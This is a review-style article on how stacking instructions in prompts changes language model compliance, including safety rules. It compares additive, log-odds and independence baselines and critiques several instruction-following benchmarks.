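# Evidence that combined instructions change language model safety behavior non-additively

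## What it means for instructions to combine non-additively

The operators who deploy a large language model steer it mostly with written instructions. They set its role and rules in a system prompt, which is placed before the conversation, and the user's message follows. In ordinary use, the model therefore has several demands to meet in every reply, and anyone responsible for its safety has to know how it behaves under all of them together.

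Instructions combine additively when their separate effects predict the effect of using them together. When they don't, there is an interaction, which is the gap between the observed effect of the combination and the effect predicted from its parts. For example, the system prompt for an assistant on a pharmacy chain's website might contain a safety rule, a persona (a character to speak as) and a format rule. The safety rule is never to suggest more than the dose on the label, and to send anyone who asks for more to a pharmacist. The persona is Max, a relaxed friend who never lectures, and the format rule is that every answer must be a numbered list of exactly five steps. A customer writes that the label dose of a painkiller has stopped working and asks how much people really take. The operator has tested the safety rule by itself, then with the persona, then with the format rule, and each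 addition did little damage. Nobody has tested all three at once, so the operator doesn't know whether these small separate effects predict what the full prompt does.

That definition leaves open how to make the prediction. There are several sensible ways, and they can disagree by a factor of two.

### What the experiments count

An instruction is a single demand on the model's output or conduct that can be checked separately. Many papers call this a "constraint", as *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) notes. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, and a false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request.

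Studies of instruction following mostly report two numbers. The pass rate is the share of responses that satisfy one given instruction, often averaged over instructions. The joint pass rate is the share of responses that satisfy every instruction in the prompt. Harada and colleagues write $s_i^j = 1$ when the response to prompt $i$ satisfies instruction $j$, and 0 otherwise. For $m$ prompts with $n$ instructions each,

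$$\text{average pass rate} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_i^j, \qquad \text{joint pass rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_i^j.$$

If a response scores 1 for each instruction it follows and 0 for each it doesn't, the product of those scores is 1 only when it follows every instruction. A response that follows nine of ten instructions scores 90% on the per-instruction average but adds nothing to the joint rate, which is the share of responses that follow all their instructions.

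An experiment on refusal measures one outcome across many prompts, whereas an experiment on formatting rules measures many outcomes within one prompt, so the two need different baselines. Each response either refuses or does not, and instructions can raise or lower the refusal rate. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect this rate, which are how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses at all. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts mainly change how readily models refuse.

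### Three baselines

For many outcomes in one prompt, the usual choice is the independence baseline: the joint pass rate expected if each instruction succeeded or failed regardless of the others. With pass rates $q_1, \dots, q_n$ it is the product

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n.$$

If a model passes each of eight instructions 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes all eight 43% of the time. A steep fall in the joint pass rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the instructions interact.

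The product must also use a single model's pass rates on the specific instructions being combined. Suppose one model passes each instruction 90% of the time and another passes each 10% of the time. Their average pass rate is 50%, and squaring that average gives 25% for two instructions together. The actual average is 41% (81% for the first model and 1% for the second), even though each model passes the two instructions independently.

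For a single outcome such as refusal, let $p_0$ be its rate with neither of two factors present, $p_A$ and $p_B$ the rates with one of them, and $p_{AB}$ the rate with both. The simplest prediction adds the changes in percentage points:

$$p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_0.$$

The alternative adds effects on the log-odds scale, the one that logistic regression uses. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, $L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the prediction is

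$$L(p_{AB}) = L(p_A) + L(p_B) - L(p_0).$$

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time. It complies 8% of the time under framing A (the user claims to be a nurse) and also 8% under framing B (the user claims to be writing a novel). Each framing adds 6 percentage points, so adding the increases gives 2 + 6 + 6 = 14% for the two together. In odds, 2% is 0.0204 and 8% is 0.0870, so each framing multiplies the odds by 4.26. Multiplying by 4.26 twice gives odds of 0.37, or a probability of about 27%.

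One can also apply the independence idea to this case. Each framing alone leaves 92/98 of the refusals in place, so both together would leave 98% × (92/98)², or 86.4%, and the model would comply 13.6% of the time. Multiplying the compliance ratios instead (each framing quadruples the rate) gives 32%.

| Rule for combining the two effects | Predicted compliance under A and B | What an observed 27% would be |
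|---|---|---|
| Add percentage points | 14% | an excess of 13 points |
| Multiply refusal ratios | 13.6% | an excess of about 13 points |
| Add log-odds | 27% | no interaction |
| Multiply compliance ratios | 32% | a shortfall of 5 points |

The same experiment shows a large interaction, none, or one in the opposite direction, depending on the scale. Unlike ratios, percentage points and log-odds lead to the same conclusion whether one counts refusals or compliances. They also agree on the sign of the interaction when the joint rate is above 27% or below 14%. Between those rates they disagree, so the claim that the framings interact can be judged only on a stated scale.

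Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects, an issue epidemiologists have argued about for decades. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this with lung cancer risk, which was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is 2.99 percentage points higher than it would be if the separate effects simply added, but the combined risk ratio is only 0.78 times the product of the separate risk ratios. The paper also shows that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale. A report of an interaction that doesn't specify the scale therefore conveys very little beyond the fact that both factors have an effect.

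*The Alignment Veto* (2025) fits a logistic regression to refusals, with separate terms for the tier of the question, the framing of the prompt and the country it concerns. The printed coefficients imply a refusal rate of about 10% in the reference condition, 17% for a third-tier question, 31% for a country in the Middle East or North Africa, and 45% for the two together. The regression has no interaction term, so these effects add on the log-odds scale. But adding the percentage-point increases would predict 38%, so a reader who looked only at the rates would find a seven-point interaction that is not in the regression.

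Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue for the odds scale in *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study of model actions that humans would disapprove of. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by less than 1.2. This is a good argument when the aim is to learn what changes a model's behavior, but a weaker one when the aim is to count harm. VanderWeele and Knol defend the difference scale because it gives the number of people affected, and the same reasoning applies here. If 10,000 harmful requests arrive under both framings, the difference between 14% and 27% is 1,300 more harmful replies, even if the effects add exactly in log-odds. I don't expect one scale to replace the other, so a study should report both.

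Some interactions are present on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Effect reversal is never removable, because stretching the scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. In their example, a hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). If a persona makes the pharmacy assistant more cautious when used alone but less cautious when combined with the format rule, the two instructions interact on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox also warn against treating only reversals as important, because reversals are rare and many removable interactions matter in practice.

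### From two factors to three

Rearranging the percentage-point prediction gives the usual definition of a two-way interaction,

$$I_{AB} = p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0 = (p_{AB} - p_B) - (p_A - p_0).$$

The interaction is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. The log-odds version uses $L(p)$ in place of each $p$. In the worked example, the interaction is 13 percentage points on the probability scale and zero on the log-odds scale.

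A three-way interaction repeats the step. It is the interaction of A and B when C is present, minus their interaction when C is absent:

$$I_{ABC} = p_{ABC} - p_{AB} - p_{AC} - p_{BC} + p_A + p_B + p_C - p_0.$$

Suppose a model complies 2% of the time with no framing, any one of three framings, or any two of them, but 40% of the time with all three. Every two-way interaction is zero, and the three-way interaction is 38 percentage points. The choice of scale hardly matters here because there are no smaller effects to add up. The interaction order is three in this case, since that is the number of factors that must be combined to produce an effect that smaller combinations do not predict.

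However, a surprising result from three factors can come from interactions between pairs of them, without a third-order interaction. Berrington de González and Cox reanalyse a study of oral cancer in Indian men, where smoking multiplied the odds of disease by 2.45, chewing tobacco by 9.27 and alcohol by 2.56. The product is 58, but men with all three habits had an odds ratio of only 16.3. Most of the shortfall already appeared in men who smoked and chewed, whose odds ratio was 8.5 when the product would be 22.7. Predicting the odds ratio for all three habits from those for each habit and each pair gives 17.1, close to the observed 16.3, so the interaction on this multiplicative scale is of order two.

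Three factors together can also do more harm than the sum of their separate effects even when each pair does less. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis and Bamia, 2020) extends the alternating sum to any number of factors and applies it to mortality among 15,903 Greek women, with poor diet, obesity and smoking as the factors. On a scale of relative risk, each pair did slightly less harm than the sum of its parts when the third factor was absent. All three together did more, with an excess of 1.20, which splits into a three-way term of 1.98 and pairwise terms that sum to −0.78. Neither the total nor the pairwise terms were statistically significant, so the example is more useful for illustrating the calculation than as medical evidence. In these estimates, testing only the pairs would have wrongly suggested that all three factors together do less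 harm than the sum of their separate effects. Katsoulis and Bamia also note that the total excess can be zero because the two-way and three-way terms cancel, so the instructions in a full prompt may interact even when the prompt behaves as the individual instructions predict.

Twenty on-off settings make 1,048,576 possible prompts but only 1,140 triples. If no interaction involves more than three settings, a tester who covers every on-off combination within each triple can predict the results for all the other prompts. Software testers make a similar assumption, based on records of how many settings it took to trigger past faults, and the hope is that prompts behave the same way.

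### Why a combination fails

When a model breaks one rule in a prompt full of them, there are at least three possible causes, and they have different remedies.

The instructions may contradict each other. If the pharmacy's format rule demanded only a number of milligrams, no reply could both obey it and send the customer to a pharmacist. The conflict would come from how the prompt was written, so failing to follow both instructions would not be evidence about the model.

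There may be a load effect, in which an instruction's pass rate falls because of the number of other instructions present. Twenty extra rules about opening hours and returns might make the assistant less likely to follow the dose rule, though none of them mentions doses. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, fits a curve to such a decline across 15 models. With $k$ instructions in the prompt, the average pass rate is close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), so each further instruction lowers it to about 92% of its previous value.

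Particular instructions may also interfere with each other, even when they are compatible. A model told to play Max, a friend who never lectures, may drop a referral to a pharmacist that it would keep under any other persona, even though a friend can make that referral without lecturing. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) found this kind of interference between two formatting instructions. When given only one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed it, whether it asked for exactly five bullet points or for a section headed "Assumptions". When given both, it never followed both in the same answer, although it could have done so.

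Replacing the suspect instruction with an unrelated one of similar length and difficulty can show whether a failure comes from load or interference. If the failure persists, load is the more likely cause. If it disappears, the cause was the particular pairing of instructions.

The choice of baseline can also blur the distinction between a general drop in performance from adding instructions and conflict between particular instructions. Anand and Chattaraj score a pair as $P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)$, with the two pass rates taken from prompts that contain one instruction each. Any general drop from adding a second instruction therefore counts as conflict between the two. Vasileva instead looks for interference by measuring how failures occur together among prompts with the same number of instructions, which controls for that drop. Elsewhere, the same paper compares joint success with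 a product of pass rates and reports a "synergy" of 26 points at $k = 1$, where there is only one instruction and so nothing to combine. This is probably because the pass rates are averaged over all prompt sizes up to twelve instructions, which makes them too low for a prompt with one.

Multiplication alone may also not fully explain a drop in how often models follow all their instructions. *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding models, reports that most advanced models satisfy all their instructions less than half the time once there are three or more, and attributes this to probabilities multiplying. Multiplying three 90% pass rates gives 73%, and the average pass rate has to be under about 79% for the product to fall below 50%. Ruling out a load effect, where adding instructions lowers the pass rate for each one, therefore requires knowing the individual pass rates at that prompt size and whether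 they had already dropped.

Logical conflicts are the easiest of the three to remove in advance. Harada and colleagues combined only compatible instructions, and Vasileva rejected impossible sets before the main test and studied some impossible ones separately. Anand and Chattaraj drew their stacks at random, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts. They list 15 impossible pairs among their 22 instructions, so any stack of 20 contains at least three of these pairs, and no model can get a perfect score at that size.

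Even with a list of instruction pairs that can't both be followed, it is hard to tell why a single reply failed. In one of Anand and Chattaraj's examples, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and returned valid JSON, a data format, as instructed. It failed four of the other instructions: a closing summary line, an "Assumptions" heading, a title of at most ten words and all-lowercase text. Anand and Chattaraj say JSON made all four impossible, but their own list of impossible pairs includes only the summary line and the heading. The model could have followed the other two, because a JSON reply can open with a line containing only a bracket and can use lowercase keys.

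## Experiments that increase the number of instructions

The simplest way to study how instructions combine is to keep adding them to a prompt and count how many the model still follows. The joint pass rate falls in every such experiment. Part of the drop is compounding (the multiplication of individual pass rates), and part may be the load effect. Only the rest could be evidence that particular instructions interact.

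### Up to ten instructions at a time

Harada and colleagues kept the task fixed and added more instructions. Their text test adds one to ten instructions to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. The instructions come from a pool of 15, which includes a set number of bullet points and a ban on commas. Their code test adds one to six style rules to each of 500 short Python problems. Programs check every instruction, which matters because GPT-4o passed 66% of the answers when it judged ten-instruction prompts, while the programs passed 21%.

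GPT-4o followed a single text instruction 94% of the time and all ten together 21% of the time. Its average pass rate per instruction fell much less, from 94% to 85%. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, went from following a single instruction 80% of the time to following all ten 0% of the time, while o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting followed all ten 78% of the time.

These figures can be used to separate compounding from load within one model. Raising the single-instruction pass rate to the tenth power gives the chance of passing all ten instructions expected from compounding alone. Raising the average pass rate at ten instructions to the same power gives the chance expected from compounding and load together.

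| Model and test | Pass rate alone | Average pass rate at full count | Compounding only | Compounding and load | Observed joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ten text instructions | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten text instructions | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| o3-mini (high), ten text instructions | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, six code rules | 93% | 94% | 65% | 69% | 68% |
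| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six code rules | 96% | 80% | 78% | 26% | 1% |

Harada and colleagues did this more carefully, using a separate pass rate for each instruction. With ten text instructions, the product of the pass rates for each instruction given alone differed from the joint pass rate by 34 percentage points on average across six models. When the rates came from ten-instruction prompts instead, the difference was 2 points. Adding instructions therefore lowers the pass rates of individual instructions, and these small losses compound into a large drop in the joint pass rate.

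The averages in the table are cruder, and the first row probably overstates the load effect. GPT-4o's pass rates for the 15 text instructions range from 62% (using a letter a set number of times) to 100%, and they average 90%, compared with 94% in the table. The single-instruction prompts must have contained more of the easy instructions, so some of the drop from 94% to 85% comes from the change in mix. Multiplying the rates for a typical ten of these 15 instructions gives about 34%, which is a better estimate than 54% of the pass rate expected from compounding alone.

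The code test avoids this problem at six rules, because every prompt then contains all six. GPT-4o's pass rates for each of the six rules alone multiply to 68%, and it followed all six together 68% of the time, so there was no sign of load or interaction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed all six together 1% of the time.

One rule, a 79-character limit on lines, accounts for that collapse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 99% and 20%. Claude's 95-point drop on this rule lowers its average across all six by 16 points, which is its entire fall from 96% to 80%. Compliance with the other five rules barely fell, whereas a general load effect should have reduced compliance more widely.

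Another rule may be interfering. One of the six requires the text of the MIT License, a standard software license, which usually includes a 78-character line. A model that pastes the license in as Python comments adds a "#" and a space to each line, bringing that one to 80 characters. If this is the cause, the two interfering rules are still compatible, since a model could satisfy both by breaking the line earlier. This is a guess, because Harada and colleagues break the pass rates down by how many rules are present, not by which ones. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, uses the same drop to argue that such data cannot separate a model's own limit from the extra difficulty of the combined task.

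The pass rates in the text test come from ten-instruction prompts, so they already include any harm that one instruction does to another. The close match between their product and the joint pass rate shows that failures are close to independent once all ten instructions are present, but it doesn't rule out interference between the instructions.

Harada and colleagues also asked whether the number of instructions is enough to predict the joint pass rate. They fitted a logistic regression with the count $n$ as its only input,

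$$L(p_{\text{joint}}) = a + bn,$$

where $L$ is the log-odds, and tested it on tasks and sets of instructions that it had not seen. Its predictions were within about 10 points. A regression trained on one to nine text instructions predicted the result at ten within 3 points on average, but one trained on up to five missed by 15. Telling the regression which instructions were present hardly helped, with an error of about 2 points at ten instructions either way.

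The regression is useful for estimating how well a model handles ten instructions in general. However, it predicts an average over many combinations, and a few bad combinations may barely change that average, so its accuracy provides little evidence about whether particular instructions interact.

### Hundreds of rules

Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) tested many more instructions at once with IFScale, which Kutomanov describes in detail. Each of 20 models had to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words. Every instruction was the same kind, to include a particular word, and the score was the share of those words that appeared. Because this score is an average pass rate, compounding cannot lower it, so any decline is a load effect.

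The best model included 68% of the words when asked for 500. Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three shapes of decline:

- In a threshold decline, the model is almost perfect up to some number of words and then gets worse quickly (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).
- In a linear decline, it loses ground steadily (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4).
- In an exponential decline, most of the loss comes early (GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout).

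Most errors on long lists were omissions. When a list had 150 to 200 words, models missed words late in the list more often than those near the start, but on longer lists the errors were spread evenly. A joint pass rate would be useless for 500 words, since a model that included each word 99% of the time would include all of them less than 1% of the time.

Kutomanov objects that the number of required words isn't a clean measure of load. A bare list of the words would satisfy every rule, but Jaroslawicz and colleagues rejected bare lists, as well as any report that another model judged incoherent. All the words therefore have to fit into one coherent text, so the writing itself gets harder as the list grows.

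The layout of the rules could matter as well as their number. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. It presented the rules as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Every prompt included five fixed rules, such as a required closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words.

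Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules 94% of the time with ten rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and never with 80. If failures were independent and the average pass rate per rule had stayed at its ten-rule level, it would have followed all the rules 88% of the time with 20, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80. The average rule also got easier as the list grew, because the five fixed rules were harder than the word rules and made up half of the ten-rule list but only 3% of the longest one. Compounding alone therefore can't explain the decline, though some of it may come from the difficulty of fitting more required words into one essay.

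By 80 rules, all five models had a joint pass rate of 2% or less, whatever the format or placement. Rates this low have little room to fall, so they can't show whether format and placement still matter, but the average pass rate does show differences. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised the average pass rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The effect of format on Gemini 3.5 Flash also depended on the number of rules. From 40 rules upward, its results with prose and tables dropped sharply, and at 80 they were 11 and 15 points below plain text, while no other model lost more than 2.5 points. Eliav found that many of the failed replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules.

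Some of the load effect may come from the model having to find the instructions. Epstein and colleagues, in a test also described by Kutomanov, gave models up to six formatting requirements at different points in a long dialogue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average pass rate fell from 100% with one requirement to 74% with six. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the average across three models by 22 points.

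Kutomanov's own experiment removes both the search and the competition for space. The model receives a stream of unconnected nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and must copy the text, replacing every "lake" with "stone". No rule can affect what another requires, and each occurrence of a listed word is a separate trial with one right answer. The experiment included 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials, all on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024.

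Even here, each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, which cuts the odds by about a third. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, or about 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. In all nine requests with 256 rules, the model's answer lost the structure of the text entirely.

Accuracy depended on more than the number of rules. With eight rules and a text made from eight distinct words, so that every word needed replacing, the model got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 distinct words, it got nearly all of them right, although the text was longer. The effects of text length and position in the answer were also non-additive on the log-odds scale. Doubling the length of the text lowered the log-odds by 1.4 to 1.8 near the start of the answer and by almost nothing far into it. However,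 the experiment does not test whether any two rules interfere with each other.

### Thirty-six kinds of instruction

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses shorter but more varied lists of instructions. It gives 15 models a topic, such as renewable energy, and one to twelve instructions drawn from 36 types. These range from easy ones, such as avoiding one word, to awkward ones, such as writing sentences whose lengths form the same sequence forwards and backwards. Programs made all 369,753 checks of whether the models followed the instructions.

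Vasileva fitted the curve 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), where $k$ is the number of instructions, to the average pass rate on prompts with one to eight instructions. The curve predicted the averages for nine to twelve instructions with a mean error of 0.2 points. The joint pass rate dropped from 70.7% at one instruction to 5.7% at eight and 1.4% at twelve.

Few of the models' results resemble that curve. GPT-5.5's average pass rate fell from 98% with one instruction to 80% with eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 81% to 12%. Claude 4.7 Opus's rose from 79% with one instruction to 85% with three, then fell to 66% with eight.

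Compliance differs just as much between instructions. Models avoided a banned word 98% of the time when that was the only instruction and 90% of the time across all instruction counts. They wrote the exact number of paragraphs requested 100% of the time when that was the only instruction and 40% of the time across all counts. Pass rates fell from their starting level twice as fast for instructions about the structure of the whole text as for instructions about words and letters. Vasileva's explanation is that a model has to keep count of paragraphs throughout the answer, while including a required word takes one decision.

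### What φ can and cannot detect

To find out whether instructions interfere, Vasileva measured how often pairs of them fail together. The measure is the phi coefficient, φ, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. Among prompts that contain both A and B,

$$\varphi = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(A))\,P(B)\,(1-P(B))}},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of responses that satisfy A. It is zero when passing A reveals nothing about passing B, positive when they tend to pass or fail together, and negative when one tends to pass as the other fails. If each instruction passes half the time, independence gives a joint pass rate of 25%. A φ of 0.067 raises that to 26.7%, and a φ of 0.5 raises it to 37.5%.

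Vasileva calculated φ for 601 pairs of instructions in each model, holding the number of instructions constant to control for load, and took each pair's median across models. The mean of these medians was +0.067, and just over half the pairs lay within 0.05 of zero. The few high values came from pairs of instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, φ was 0.50 between requiring an exact number of sentences and requiring an acrostic with one sentence per letter, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

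Vasileva concludes from this that instructions don't interfere in pairs and that no choice of instructions would avoid the collapse, but φ isn't enough to support that conclusion. Suppose the pharmacy assistant obeys the dose rule 90% of the time with most other instructions but only 40% of the time when the prompt includes the Max persona. If it breaks the dose rule equally often whether or not it manages to sound like Max, φ is zero, even though adding the persona lowered compliance with the dose rule by 50 percentage points. Because φ is calculated only from prompts that contain both instructions, it can't measure harm caused by the mere presence of one of them.

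Detecting that harm requires the replacement test described earlier, with another instruction in Max's place. The median across 15 models also hides any strong link that exists in only a few of them. A low φ is good evidence that failures seldom occur in matched pairs, but it does not rule out the kind of interference that Anand and Chattaraj tested for directly in all 231 pairs of their 22 instructions.

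### Why pooled averages mislead

The average pass rate fell from 70.7% with one instruction to about 41% with eight. If the instructions were independent, all eight would pass together less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸), but the observed rate was 5.7%. Although that rate is close to 0.707⁸, or about 6%, the match is not evidence that the instructions are independent or that load has no effect.

| Calculation for eight instructions | Joint pass rate |
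|---|---|
| Pass rate alone (70.7%), to the eighth power | 6.2% |
| Average pass rate at eight (40.7%), to the eighth power | 0.08% |
| Each model's own pass rate at eight, to the eighth power, then averaged | 1.5% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

The match with 6.2% is a coincidence, because two errors cancel out. Using the pass rate for one instruction ignores load, which makes the prediction too high. Averaging 15 unequal models first makes it too low, as in the earlier example with two models, and raising the average to the eighth power makes this error much larger. GPT-5.5's 80% becomes 17% at the eighth power, while Llama 3.1 405B's 43% becomes 0.1%. Calculating each model's prediction separately and then averaging raises the overall prediction from 0.08% to 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of the 1.5%.

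Differences in difficulty between instructions can move the joint pass rate above or below the power of the average pass rate. Suppose a model always follows easy instructions and follows hard ones 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. If every prompt pairs an easy instruction with a hard one, the joint pass rate is 40%, below the 49% expected from squaring the average. If half the prompts contain two easy instructions and half contain two hard ones, the joint pass rate is the average of 100% and 16%, or 58%, which is above the expected rate. Mixing instructions at random brings it slightly below.

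A proper comparison within one model needs each instruction's pass rate alone, its pass rate at the instruction count being tested, and the joint pass rate for the same prompts, with averaging done last. Harada and colleagues come close to this. Vasileva reports average pass rates for each model at every count, but gives each model's joint pass rate only as an average over all counts, along with the count at which it first drops below 50%.

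Those thresholds still allow a rough check. Claude 4.7 Opus first fell below 50% at six instructions, so at five it followed all of them at least half the time. Its average pass rate at five was 80%, so if instructions passed independently, it would follow all five 0.80⁵, or 33%, of the time. For GPT-5.5 at six instructions, the joint pass rate was at least 50%, compared with 40% under independence. A correlation of 0.067 between every pair of instructions would raise Claude's 33% only to about 38% in the beta-binomial model, a standard way of adding shared variation to independent trials. So within the strongest models, either failures cluster in some responses more than the mean φ suggests, or easy instructions tended to appear in the same prompts.

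Averaging also explains the "synergy" of 26.4 points that Vasileva reports for prompts with one instruction, where the true surplus must be zero. Subtracting 26.4 points from the observed pass rate of 70.7% gives a baseline of 44.3%. The average pass rate over all instruction counts is 42.8% if every check has equal weight, and about 45% if every instruction type has equal weight. The baseline therefore almost certainly pools pass rates over all instruction counts.

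A baseline like that is too low for short lists and too high for long ones, so it produces a surplus that shrinks as instructions are added, which is the pattern Vasileva describes. She rules out extra effort by the models and calls the surplus a base-rate artifact, but still presents it as models doing better than independence predicts. Near eight instructions, the pooled pass rate is about right and the reported surplus is about 4 points. That agrees with the gap between 1.5% and 5.7% in the table, so a small surplus is probably real.

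### Remedies, answer limits and screening

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. One, asking the model to plan before writing, made no difference. The average pass rate kept 95.2% of its value with each added instruction, compared with 94.8% for a control prompt of the same length. Another, asking the model to check and revise its answer, did not raise the joint pass rate for Claude 4.7 Opus, but raised it by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

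Five attempts at each prompt helped more, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent. If a model follows every instruction with probability $p$, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^5$. At $p = 30\%$ that is 83%, a gain of 53 points. The largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points, where independence predicted 51 to 54, because the same prompts kept failing. This would be expected if some prompts contain an instruction the model can hardly ever follow, such as an exact number of characters, so interference isn't needed to explain it either.

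The planning experiment's more important result came by accident, from a higher limit on answer length in its control prompts. The higher limit alone moved the point at which DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint pass rate fell below 50% from three instructions to five. The share of its pass rate that the model kept with each added instruction rose from 73% to 88%. More than half of the apparent effect of adding instructions was therefore due to the length limit. Most models in the main test were limited to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), including any reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second.

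Missing tags have a similar effect. Models had to put the final answer between tags. When the tags were missing, the programs scored the whole output, including any reasoning, so one formatting error could cause many instructions to fail at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on satisfiable prompts were false refusals. All of these problems lower the average pass rate and make instruction failures cluster in the same responses, so they could explain part of the surplus over what independence predicts.

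The effect of screening out impossible sets is harder to assess. The program that assembled the prompts rejected about 32% of random sets of four instructions and about 98% of sets of twelve, so the long lists are a small and unusual subset of the possible combinations. Vasileva checked whether the instructions in long lists were harder on average, judged by their pass rates alone, and found no significant difference. Performance also collapsed by five or six instructions when all of them were easy. These checks make it unlikely that harder instructions caused the decline, but they don't show whether screening changed which instructions appeared together, which matters for any claim about pairs.

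The newest models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Eliav tested in July 2026. Scores can vary widely between models. On the same ten instructions, GPT-4o scored 21% and o3-mini scored 78%. The instruction counts at which the tested models failed are therefore a poor guide to where later models will fail.

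## Experiments that test instructions in pairs

To test whether one instruction makes a model less likely to follow another, researchers have to try each pair in its own prompt and each instruction alone. Counting how many instructions a model follows is not enough. Anand and Chattaraj tested every pair of 22 instructions this way, and their strongest conflicts are far too large to be explained by the general effect of adding instructions. Vasileva found that failures are nearly uncorrelated, but the two findings need not conflict because the studies measured different things.

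### Every pair of 22 instructions

Anand and Chattaraj wrote 24 instructions and used the 22 that a program can check. Some concern format (valid JSON, a closing "Summary:" line), length (at most 50 words, exactly five bullet points), or words the response must include or avoid. Others require extra material, such as a section headed "Assumptions", a line stating a confidence level, or two named sources.

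They first combined up to 20 of these instructions at random. With a single instruction, the average pass rate was about 96%. With 20, it was about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The ranking depends on the task. On short programming problems, GPT-5-mini matched Sonnet at 44% and Gemini came last at 34%.

Impossible combinations explain part of this fall. Nine of the 15 logically impossible pairs require JSON, which rules out bullet points, section headings and an opening "Answer:". Three require all-lowercase text, which rules out labels with a capital letter. Two require the whole reply to be in a code block, and the last combines a 50-word maximum with a 150-word minimum.

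A model that ignored the instructions for JSON, lowercase, the code block and one of the length limits would avoid all 15 contradictions, and could still follow 16 to 18 instructions in a stack of 20. A model that replies in JSON can follow at most 10 to 12 of the 20. Replying in JSON could by itself explain a fall as large as Sonnet's, but not one as large as GPT-5-mini's.

Anand and Chattaraj gave each model all 231 pairs of instructions, along with requests for advice. A pair counts as a conflict if its joint pass rate is below the rate predicted from single-instruction prompts, assuming the two instructions act independently, and as a synergy if it is above that rate. At the usual 5% significance level, 231 tests would produce about 12 false alarms even if no instructions interacted. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms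 among the flagged pairs to 5%.

| Model | Average pass rate with 20 instructions | Conflicts among the 15 impossible pairs | Conflicts among the 216 other pairs | Synergies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 15 | 26 (12%) | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 14 | 34 (16%) | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 13 | 23 (11%) | 27 |

The test can miss a pair of instructions that can't both be followed if the model often fails one of them on its own, because the baseline is then already low. JSON is the main source of conflict in all three models.

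### What the strongest conflicts have in common

Sonnet's ten strongest conflicts among the satisfiable pairs run from 45 to 100 percentage points below the baseline. These are six of them.

| Pair | Pass rates alone | Joint pass rate | Gap from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullets; "Assumptions" section with two or more items | 100%, 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| Valid JSON; title of at most ten words | 100%, 100% | 0% | −100 points |
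| Closing "Summary:" line; "Confidence:" line | 100%, 95% | 0% | −95 points |
| Exactly three numbered citations; two or more named sources | 90%, 85% | 5% | −71 points |
| At most 50 words; "Reasoning" heading | 100%, 100% | 40% | −60 points |
| Three or more bullets; exactly three numbered citations | 100%, 90% | 45% | −45 points |

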